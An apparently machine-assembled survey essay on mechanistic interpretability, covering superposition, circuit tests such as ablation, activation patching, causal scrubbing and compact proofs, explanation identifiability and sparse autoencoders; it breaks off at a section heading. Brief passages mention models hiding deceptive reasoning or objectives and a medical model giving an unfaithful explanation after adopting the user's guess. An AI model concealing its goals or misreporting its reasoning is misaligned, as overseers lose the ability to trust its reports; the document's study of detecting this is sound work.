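# Complete reverse-engineering of neural networks, and partial interpretability tools as supervision for other methods

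## What it would mean to reverse-engineer a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to work out how it computes its answers. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are right. Engineers design this procedure, but they don't choose the method the network learns for producing its answers. The field's original goal was to work backwards from the trained weights to a full account of that method.

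### Inside a language model

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer changes it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. The list at a given layer for a given token is called an activation. Weights stay the same once training ends, while every new text produces new activations.

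Almost all current language models share one design, the transformer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out a way of looking at it that is now standard in the field. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between tokens: a head at the word "she" might fetch something about a person the text named earlier. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. The MLP multiplies the activation by a grid of weights to get a longer list of numbers, the neurons, typically four times as many as the activation has entries. It then applies a simple nonlinear rule to each neuron, such as replacing negative values with zero, and multiplies by a second grid to return to the original length. Neither part overwrites the activation. Each adds to it:

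new activation = old activation + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. By the last layer, it equals the token's original list plus every head's and MLP's output. This makes reverse-engineering easier because researchers can split the total into what each head and MLP added.

A transformer with no layers is easy to understand. It maps each token directly to a score for every possible next token, so it can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". Elhage and colleagues started with this case, then studied networks with one and two layers and no MLPs. They said that fully reverse-engineering large models was still a very long way off.

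### Why having every weight is not enough

Someone who has a network's weights can rerun any of its computations and inspect any activation. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) granted that this amounts to a complete description, but said that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog. They understood the training code, which can be fewer than 100 lines long, far better than the millions of weights it produces.

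In Lillicrap and Kording's view, a network's weights are not a compact description of it. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 games, but a player who follows three rules never loses, and a person can remember, teach and adapt those rules. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go. They suspected that networks trained on a complicated world have no compact description either, in which case the attempt to reverse-engineer them completely would fail.

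Elhage and colleagues compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The compiled file contains the whole computation but is nearly useless to a human reader, while the source code describes the same computation in named parts that a person can follow. The comparison makes the project sound a little more promising than it is. Every compiled program started as source code, but nobody wrote any for a neural network, so a readable version may not exist.

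### Features, circuits and superposition

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues asked what would happen if researchers spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron and connection in a network. They worked mostly on InceptionV1, an image classifier, and described it in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of some behaviour.

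One neuron in InceptionV1 illustrates both a feature and a circuit. It detects cars through its incoming weights, which connect it to detectors for windows in the upper part of the image patch it covers and for wheels in the lower part. The feature is "car", and the circuit consists of the window detectors, the wheel detectors and the weights that join them to the car neuron.

The next layer has no car neuron. The network instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and the term now applies whenever a network represents more features than it has neurons (or, in an activation without distinct neurons, more features than dimensions). Superposition saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place.

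*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) stores three colours in two numbers, using arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. Red is the direction (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), each 120 degrees from the other two. Taking the dot product of the stored pair with each direction, and replacing negative results with zero, reads the colour back.

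- Pure red gives 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others, so only red survives.
- Red and green together give 1/2, 1/2 and −1: the right pair, at half strength.
- Red, green and blue together add up to (0, 0), so white looks exactly like black.

Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. Some overlap is unavoidable because a space holds no more perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that, with *d* neurons and well-spread directions, a readout of this kind can identify any combination of active features if their number is at most on the order of √*d*. For random combinations, it nearly always succeeds with up to the order of *d*/log *n* active features, where *n* is the total number of features.

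Training produces such arrangements even though nobody specifies them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a tiny network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a review, describes superposition in large language models as still a hypothesis. Researchers find many neurons that respond to several unrelated things, as superposition predicts, but such neurons can also arise in other ways.

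Whatever causes them, these mixed neurons make a network harder to reverse-engineer. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron that responds to five features feeds into another that responds to five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features. Listing a network's neurons is easy, but doesn't tell us which features it represents.

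### What "complete" might mean

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in the field do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". They probably don't agree on when such a description is complete either, so two people who disagree about whether complete reverse-engineering is possible may mean different things by it. At least four meanings are worth distinguishing.

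The most demanding form of reverse-engineering is an account of every behaviour on every input. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, argues that safety requires claims such as "a model will never lie". Such a claim covers inputs that nobody has tried, while ordinary testing measures average performance on a sample. Olah hoped that researchers could go through a complete set of features one by one, instead of the endless supply of possible inputs, but called the idea vague and highly speculative. Elhage and colleagues had suggested the same approach in 2022. If researchers had every feature, they could begin to show that certain types of circuit do not exist, and might catch dangers they had not thought to test for. Elhage and colleagues called this a significant step towards such claims, which seems the right strength, since a list of features does not yet show what the features do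 in combination.

A much smaller aim is to explain one behaviour on all inputs. The early circuits work came close with curve detectors, neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges at a particular angle. Olah and colleagues offered seven lines of evidence for this account. For the last, they used their understanding of a curve-detecting circuit to set its weights by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. But they could not rule out that rare images activate the neurons for some other reason, and many of the smaller weights stayed unexplained. Later work often aims for less. Barez and colleagues report that researchers looking for the circuit behind a capability commonly define the capability as a set of prompts, and count the circuit as a success if it recovers the model's performance on that set. This test doesn't show whether the circuit also explains the model's performance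 on other prompts.

Reverse-engineering could also count as complete if a person could extend the account to answer any question, given time. Mathematicians seldom derive results from axioms, and programmers seldom read machine code, but both can go down to that level when a claim is in doubt. Olah wanted circuits to be that kind of foundation and expected much of the exciting work to happen at higher levels. A large model may have many millions of features, too many to study one by one, but they may come in families. Olah's example is a group of neurons that each respond to "token X in language Y"; someone who understands the pattern doesn't need to examine every combination. Completeness in this sense sounds feasible because nobody has to write down the whole account, but it is hard to test because it covers questions that nobody has asked yet.

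Lastly, a machine might hold the account and answer people's questions about it. Lillicrap and Kording suggested that humans might never be able to understand a trained network but that some future superhuman AI could. Olah compared AI-automated interpretability to the four-colour theorem, which computers have proved in a way that no human can follow. The larger worry was that people who rely on one AI to audit another need a reason to trust the auditor. Olah preferred that humans do the analysis if possible, and saw a middle ground in which AI speeds up the work while people verify the important parts.

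Advocates have moved among these aims. In 2020 Olah and colleagues suggested that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits, which is the extendable account. Olah's 2023 essay kept this account as the foundation, treated claims about all inputs as a "north star" beyond it, and kept automation as a fallback. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 authors, defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs" or to accomplish other practical goals. The second option includes much work that does not aim at a complete account. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still names reverse-engineering the network as the field's primary objective, but finds that most current research addresses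 only fragments of it.

By late 2026, Barez and colleagues treated complete reverse-engineering, which its advocates call "ambitious" interpretability, as one of six research orientations. Its advocates want to rule out hidden failures, so they need an account of everything a network computes. People must be able to understand the account, and it must be faithful, meaning that it describes what the network actually does rather than what sounds plausible. Yet one of the two measures of progress that Barez and colleagues describe for it is whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a particular behaviour, which covers only one behaviour at a time.

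### Partial tools and models that describe themselves

Researchers currently have partial tools, which reveal or test some of a network's mechanisms without explaining the whole. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a given property in the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ablation removes a component, or replaces its activation with an average, to see what changes. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another, to test its effect. An attribution graph shows which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to change the network's behaviour.

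These tools take expertise to use, and most of their results are numbers and diagrams. Researchers can instead train a language model, called an explainer model, to describe a target model's internals in words. The target may be a copy of the explainer itself, which raises the possibility that a model could report on its own workings better than an outsider could.

Belinda Li, a researcher at MIT and Anthropic, argues for pursuing that possibility in the essay *Introspective Interpretability* (February 2026). Li imagines a medical model that diagnoses acid reflux. A user can already ask such a model why, but the reason it gives may have little to do with what produced the answer. For example, it may have adopted the user's own guess. Li proposes training models so that their descriptions of themselves match their mechanisms and behaviour. Li calls the result introspection only if the model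 explains itself more accurately than a second model that has the same training and computing resources and can access the first model's inputs and outputs. Li calls this advantage privileged access. The condition excludes a model that guesses about itself as an outsider would. It also means that introspective techniques beat external explainers by definition, as Li acknowledges, so the question is which techniques meet the condition, and for which kinds of explanation.

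Li's essay concludes that introspection is unlikely ever to give complete and faithful accounts of a model's mechanisms, and that mechanism-level tools remain important for supervising and evaluating introspection. Training a model to answer correctly about its internals requires knowing the right answers, which experiments such as activation patching can supply. If the trained model then claims that a certain feature drove its output, removing that feature should change the output. Barez and colleagues, who include Li, ask for the same kind of check. They add that a self-report cannot establish that a model has no deceptive reasoning or hidden objectives, which is what people wanted a complete account to establish.

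One remaining question is how far complete reverse-engineering can go, in both small and large networks. Another is how much incomplete tools can achieve when researchers use them to train and check models that describe a network's internals in words. Researchers can study the second question before answering the first, because a tool that explains only part of a network may still supply enough correct answers to train such a model, or enough tests to catch one that makes things up. But if the same tool provides both the training answers and the tests, its errors can affect both.

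## How a proposed mechanism is tested

A wrong explanation of a network can look as convincing as a right one, which is a problem whether the goal is a complete account of the network or just reliable answers for training an explainer model. Researchers therefore test explanations by intervening on the network and observing the effect. If a circuit is the mechanism behind some behaviour, the behaviour should survive damage to the rest of the network. The tests below run roughly from weak to strong. Weak tests take little effort but miss many wrong explanations, while the strongest are so demanding that explanations of real language models score very low on them.

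### Ablating everything outside the circuit

The usual test keeps the circuit, ablates the rest of the network and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Most arguments about this test use one example, a circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022 for how the language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The right answer is "Mary". A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, so researchers can measure the behaviour as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A circuit's score is then:

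score = (circuit − floor) / (full model − floor) × 100%

The floor is what remains when researchers ablate everything, including the circuit. Take some invented numbers. The full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit alone 3.4, so the circuit recovers 3.4/4.0 = 85% of the behaviour. Now suppose another ablation method leaves a floor of 1.0 and a circuit score of 2.5. The result is (2.5 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 50%, for the same circuit in the same model. (Wang and colleagues' formula has no floor. It divides the circuit's score by the full model's, which would give 85% and 62.5%.)

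The choice of ablation method matters because each method removes different information. Zero ablation replaces an activation with zeros, which removes everything in it. Mean ablation replaces it with the average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the activation from another prompt. If every prompt in the set calls for a name, the mean or resampled activation still carries the information that a name comes next, so the circuit doesn't have to compute this itself, as it would under zero ablation. But zeros may also push the network into a state it never normally reaches, in which case a low score may be weak evidence about the circuit.

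Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices change the result. They listed six decisions in an ablation test, such as which value to substitute and whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them. No two of the seven earlier papers they compared had made the same set of choices. Wang and colleagues had reported a score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of components, the score rose substantially, and with the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median went well over 100%. A score over 100% means that the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the full model's does, even though the circuit is supposed to reproduce the model's mechanism. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position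 also lowered the score.

The result also depended on the order of averaging and taking percentages. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took a percentage. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives much higher figures, because the percentages for some prompts are in the tens of thousands. The circuit matches the model on average but differs from it on many individual prompts.

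Which connections count as part of a circuit can depend on the ablation method, even when the true mechanism is known. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs. One of them computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input, so zero ablation destroys this information while resample ablation leaves it intact. An earlier comparison had counted the connection as part of the true circuit, and three automated circuit-finding methods, all of which rely on resampling, had failed to recover that circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues also used resampling to judge the methods, and adapted two of them to work on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

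A circuit can only be right relative to a set of prompts and a method of ablation. A score of 87% is still informative, but nobody should compare it with another paper's 87% without checking the method. A high score also doesn't show that every part of the circuit is needed, since the whole network would score 100%. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that two published circuits could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they approximated the model.

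### Activation patching

Activation patching can test a single part of a circuit, whereas ablating everything outside the circuit gives one number for the whole. The researcher runs the network on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one with the same structure, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The researcher then copies one component's activation from one run into the other and recomputes the later layers.

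effect = score with the replacement − score without it

Copying a component's activations from the corrupted run into the normal run tests whether the behaviour depends on the information the component carries. Copying them the other way tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. Researchers can also patch only the connection between two components to test a claim such as "this head passes the repeated name to that head". Resample ablation is another name for patching. Unlike the whole-circuit test, patching can reveal that a claim about one part is wrong even when the circuit's overall score is good.

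### When other components take over

Both tests assume that removing an important component will noticeably harm the model's performance. In large language models, removing one often does much less harm than its importance would suggest.

Because a transformer's final activation is the sum of its components' outputs, researchers can calculate how much one component's output adds directly to the logit of the answer. This is called the direct effect. They can also ablate the component, let later layers respond, and measure the change in the logit, which is called the total effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, even though ablation should also disrupt later components that depend on the ablated one. They studied a model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such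 as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. After they ablated one layer of attention heads, a later attention layer often added more to the answer's logit than before. Some MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Wang and colleagues had seen a similar effect in GPT-2 and suspected that dropout caused it. Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of a network, which favors networks with backups. McGrath and colleagues ruled out dropout as a general explanation because their model had been trained without it.

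Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads and at ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct answer's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but its size varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

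Some of this self-repair is only a side effect of normalization. Just before it computes the logits, the network divides the activation by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the activation, so the network divides by a smaller number and the contributions of the remaining components get larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for possibly 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

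A weak response to ablation is therefore poor evidence that a component does nothing. McGrath and colleagues add that the more important components may also be the more robust ones, which would be a problem for automated methods that search for circuits by ablating parts one at a time. These methods still get some signal, because other components usually make up for only part of the ablated component's effect. But an account of everything the network computes would also have to cover the backup components, including those that do little until another component fails.

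### Causal scrubbing

A researcher could find the right components, misunderstand what each one computes, and still score 85% on the ablation test. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a test that also covers what the components compute. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the network. If a step has the same value on two inputs, the corresponding activations should be interchangeable. The test simultaneously makes every swap that the explanation allows.

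Suppose a network receives three numbers and predicts whether either of the first two is above 3. According to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two answers, and part C is irrelevant. When the network runs on (5, 6, 7), A's activation from (8, 0, 4) should work equally well, because the first number is also above 3 there. B's activation can come from any input whose second number is above 3, and C's from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, drawing new random inputs as it goes, until the network is running on a mix of activations from different inputs. In one of Redwood's experiments, the mix combined up to 51 inputs.

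The score uses the loss, a number that training tries to make small because it measures how bad the predictions are:

score = (loss with shuffled labels − loss after scrubbing) / (loss with shuffled labels − loss of the intact model) × 100%

Redwood Research first tried the test on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. Two partial versions of the explanation scored 88% and 84%. The full version, which specified more of the steps, scored 72%. More specific explanations tend to score lower because they allow more swaps and so have more chances to be wrong. Even the 72% overstates how well the full version did, because the scrubbed network had a loss of 1.22, worse than the 0.57 a model would get by ignoring the brackets and always giving the same probability.

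The second trial concerned induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" when "A" comes up again. The simple explanation of how a two-layer transformer does this recovered only 35% of the performance. Redwood's researchers raised this to 86% by letting information flow along several more paths, for instance by allowing the model to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one. I think this is the method's best result, because testing showed that a popular explanation was incomplete and then helped the researchers repair it.

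One of the method's inventors wrote a few months later that they had thought they knew how to interpret its scores but no longer did. Buck Shlegeris, another inventor, still considered the scores the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. But the low scores had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. Others reported better results on toy models, including an explanation of modular arithmetic that held up well.

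Wrong explanations can also pass the test. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. An explanation that leaves out components working against the behaviour may get too high a score. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* adds that a vague explanation can escape rejection, and a discussion there notes that if scrubbing makes the model better on some inputs and worse on others, the average loss may hardly change. As a remedy, Redwood proposes letting an opponent add detail to the explanation wherever that would lower the score most.

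### Simulating activations from the written explanation

Causal scrubbing always replaces activations with real ones from other inputs. An explanation therefore only has to sort inputs into groups, without predicting the activations for each group. A stricter test uses activations predicted from the explanation instead of real ones.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, describes this test in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from late 2025. Researchers write down when a feature activates. A person or a language model then gets the explanation and a text, but not the real activations, and predicts how active the feature will be at each token. The researchers put those predictions into the network and check whether it performs as well as before. Gao gives no formula, but the natural one has the same form as the others:

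score = (loss with the feature ablated − loss with simulated activations) / (loss with the feature ablated − loss of the intact model) × 100%

If the loss were 3.0 for the intact model, 3.4 with the feature ablated and 3.1 with simulated activations, the explanation would score (3.4 − 3.1)/(3.4 − 3.0) = 75%.

This test can catch an explanation that fits a feature's strongest activations but not its weaker ones, if the weaker ones affect the output. It gets harder to pass as researchers replace more features at once, because small errors in each prediction can add up. It doesn't test how features connect to each other, unlike causal scrubbing, which Gao lists alongside it.

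### Proofs of performance

All of these tests run on samples of inputs, so none of them can support a claim about every input, but a proof can. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy.

They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The head gives larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copies what it attends to. Each proof establishes a lower bound *b*:

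accuracy over all possible inputs ≥ *b*

Gross and colleagues score a proof by its tightness and its length. Tightness is the proven lower bound on accuracy, *b*, divided by the true accuracy. Length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to calculate *b*. Both measures are needed because a proof can do well on either one without any understanding of the network. Proving that accuracy is at least zero requires no computation, and running the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs gives the exact accuracy. Understanding the network should make it possible to shorten the proof without loosening the bound too much.

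| Proof | Lower bound on accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Use the network's division into separate paths | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use what the attention head does | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The last column is Gross and colleagues' measure of how much understanding is still missing. It counts the free parameters that someone would need to fill in by observation if the structure the proof assumes is correct. Going from the first row to the second makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. The proof can be shorter because a network of this kind that is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers in each, must also be right on the longer list of sequences built from them.

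The bound falls in the third row because a proof has to assume the worst case. Ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained parts of the network with typical values. The proof instead uses the values that would reduce accuracy most, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. The less faithful the explanation, the more these values can lower the bound. Among proofs that treated the head's attention as depending only on the size of each number, the bounds were tighter for networks where that assumption was closer to true, even when the proofs were equally long.

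The method's main difficulty also comes from having to cover the worst case. When Gross and colleagues simplified several weight matrices separately, each error was small. But the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the most damaging way, so its limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice, which would be a problem for proofs about networks with dozens of layers. One alternative would be to settle for arguments about the typical case.

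*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing mechanistic explanations produced by any method, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. That seems right in principle, but in Gross and colleagues' paper the method worked on a network that picks the largest of four numbers, and they acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into it.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

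A perfect score doesn't establish that an explanation describes how the network works, because an incompatible explanation may score just as well. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can single out one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in the same sense.

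One study used a network small enough to try every possibility, an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It was trained to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic in different ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either. These algorithms give identical results, and ideally looking inside the network would show which one it uses.

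Méloux and colleagues tried the two main strategies in the field. In the first, researchers find a circuit and then interpret it. The score for a circuit is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the whole network:

agreement = (inputs on which circuit and network agree) / (all inputs tested)

In one experiment, every possible circuit was run as a network of its own, and 85 of them always agreed with the full network. Interpreting each neuron as a logic gate that fitted its activations gave these 85 an average of 535.8 possible interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

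The other strategy starts from an algorithm and searches for it in the network. Researchers change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change to the network's activations, and check whether both give the same output. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of changes for which the outputs match. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms and found 159 different placements in the network with perfect scores, including at least one for each algorithm.

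As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of competing explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

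It is hard to say how much this should worry people who study language models. XOR has only four possible inputs (though the researchers added random noise to them), so a great many explanations will fit because there are few cases that could rule them out. Consistent with this, networks that had to compute more functions at once had fewer valid explanations, up to about four functions. Larger tasks might reduce the number further. But Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show that it does.

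For many purposes, an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it predicts and controls behaviour. Uniqueness matters more for complete reverse-engineering, whose advocates want to know what the network will do on inputs that nobody has tried. Two explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree on those inputs. Stricter tests would help, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

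### Using the strongest tests to measure progress

Gao admits that nobody has a watertight definition of fully understanding a network, but argues that progress towards complete reverse-engineering can still be measured. Gao says every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can devise. Researchers must therefore use weaker tests for now, and they make progress when they get good results on a stronger test than before. Gao compares this with research on AI capabilities, which advanced quickly on benchmarks without an agreed definition of general intelligence.

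Gao's team trained transformers with very few connections and tested the circuits it found in them by mean ablation. It took the averages over all the training text instead of over prompts for the task. Those averages no longer contain hints such as "a name comes next", so the circuit has to compute more of the answer itself. Gao acknowledges that this test is still weaker than full causal scrubbing.

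A test on which every method scores zero can't show which of two methods is better, so the most useful test is the hardest one on which some method scores above zero. This is a good argument, but Gao doesn't say which tests give the zeros. The claim presumably concerns language models, since Gross and colleagues proved bounds well above zero for their toy networks.

Gao points out that stricter tests also create an incentive problem. A team that adopts one may do better work than its predecessors but have less impressive numbers to publish. Shlegeris suspected that few researchers took up causal scrubbing partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

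Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that readers could not safely compare one paper's scores with another's. Barez and colleagues have since proposed a framework for evaluating mechanistic claims, with five dimensions and a protocol that combines them. If researchers adopted a shared protocol like this, it might at least make such comparisons possible, though Barez and colleagues still count evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems.

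## Dividing a network into understandable parts

Every test in the last section needs a list of parts to ablate, patch or describe. Because an attention head can do several jobs, or share one job with other heads, researchers have looked for units smaller than layers and heads. The main candidates are directions that a second network learns from the activations, the network's own neurons, and pieces of its weight matrices. It is fairly easy to find units that people can understand one at a time, or units that together cover everything the network computes, but a complete account needs units that meet both requirements.

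### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate features that are in superposition. An SAE takes one activation *x* and computes a much longer list of coefficients *f*, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions *d* from its dictionary:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each direction has length 1. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *c* and the dictionary to make this loss small:

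loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions could reconstruct every activation from directions that mean nothing. With a very large λ, every coefficient would be zero. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest coefficients.

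The result is a dictionary with thousands or millions of unlabeled entries. To label an entry, a person or a language model reads the texts on which its coefficient is high and guesses what they have in common. Researchers hope that each entry is one of the network's features.

The loss doesn't guarantee this, as the three colours from the first section show. Red and green add up to (1/2, √3/2), which has length 1. With λ = 0.2 and a dictionary of red, green and blue, the loss is lowest when red and green each have a coefficient of 0.8, which gives 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36. Adding a fourth entry, yellow, equal to (1/2, √3/2) reduces the loss to 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, with a single coefficient of 0.9. Training therefore favours a yellow entry, although the network stores only three colours. The penalty also makes the coefficients too small (exact reconstruction needs 1 in both cases), so the reconstruction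 omits part of the activation even when the dictionary is right.

The same pressure leads to feature splitting, in which several narrow entries replace one broad one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in transcoders, a variant of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input. When the dictionary size increased from about 4,000 entries to about 32,000, the number of entries in use grew almost in proportion. If the larger dictionaries were only finding features that the smaller ones had missed, we would expect that number to level off. In the extreme case, a dictionary could hold one entry per training example and explain nothing.

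The unexplained remainder, *x* − *x̂*, is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. Researchers measure how much it matters by replacing *x* with *x̂* in the network and checking how well the model still predicts text. Many papers report the result as the share of the loss recovered, where ablating the whole layer counts as 0% and leaving the model intact counts as 100%. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the intact model, 10 with the layer ablated and 2.4 with the SAE. The SAE then recovers (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2.0) = 95%, even though it raises the intact model's loss by 0.4.

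The damage from inserting an SAE into a model looks much worse when measured in training computation. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually degraded a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. A linear scale hides this because it treats a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, though the first undoes far more training. Leo Gao agreed that the usual baseline for scoring SAEs gives "misleadingly big numbers", while Neel Nanda warned that the conversion into training computation is hard to get right. Gao's team had put an SAE with 16 million entries into one layer of GPT-4. According to a figure cited by Bushnaq and colleagues, the model then predicted text about as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training. A complete account would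 have to replace every layer at once, and the errors could add up.

A sensible label also doesn't show that an entry reflects anything the network learned to compute. In 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on untrained transformers with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well on interpretability and reconstruction as SAEs for trained transformers. This is probably because even a random network turns each token into a distinct list of numbers, so an entry can respond to "Tuesday" and get a sensible label.

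The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on the new prompts, and probes built on a few SAE entries generally did noticeably worse. This is evidence against the idea that dictionary entries are the concepts a model uses, because a probe limited to a few such concepts should pick up fewer accidental patterns and so generalise better than one that can use any direction. It doesn't prove that the entries are wrong, since a few dozen of them may miss part of the model's representation of "harmful". But better generalisation was one of the main practical advantages people expected from SAEs, and the team then moved much of its effort away from them.

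Another criticism of SAEs is that they describe every feature as an amount of some direction, which suits a property like "this text is in French" but suits the days of the week less well. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models place the seven days around a circle in a plane. They found that moving the activation around the circle changed a model's answer to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. An SAE can represent the circle with seven entries, one per day, but this description omits the order of the days, which the model uses for its calculation.

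Other features seem to need more than two dimensions. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a method that looks for small subspaces instead of single directions. In vision models it finds a rabbit subspace, with rabbit ears in one region and rabbit faces in another. In a video of a walking wolf, the position within the wolf subspace changes as the wolf moves. A dictionary that gives each feature one direction could split such a subspace into many narrow entries, and someone would then have to notice that they belong together.

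To give a complete account, SAEs would have to leave almost none of any layer's activations unexplained, stop splitting features into more entries as the dictionary grows, and preserve the geometry that the network uses. Even then, they would describe only what the network represents at each layer, not how it computes one layer's features from the previous layer's.

### The case for single neurons

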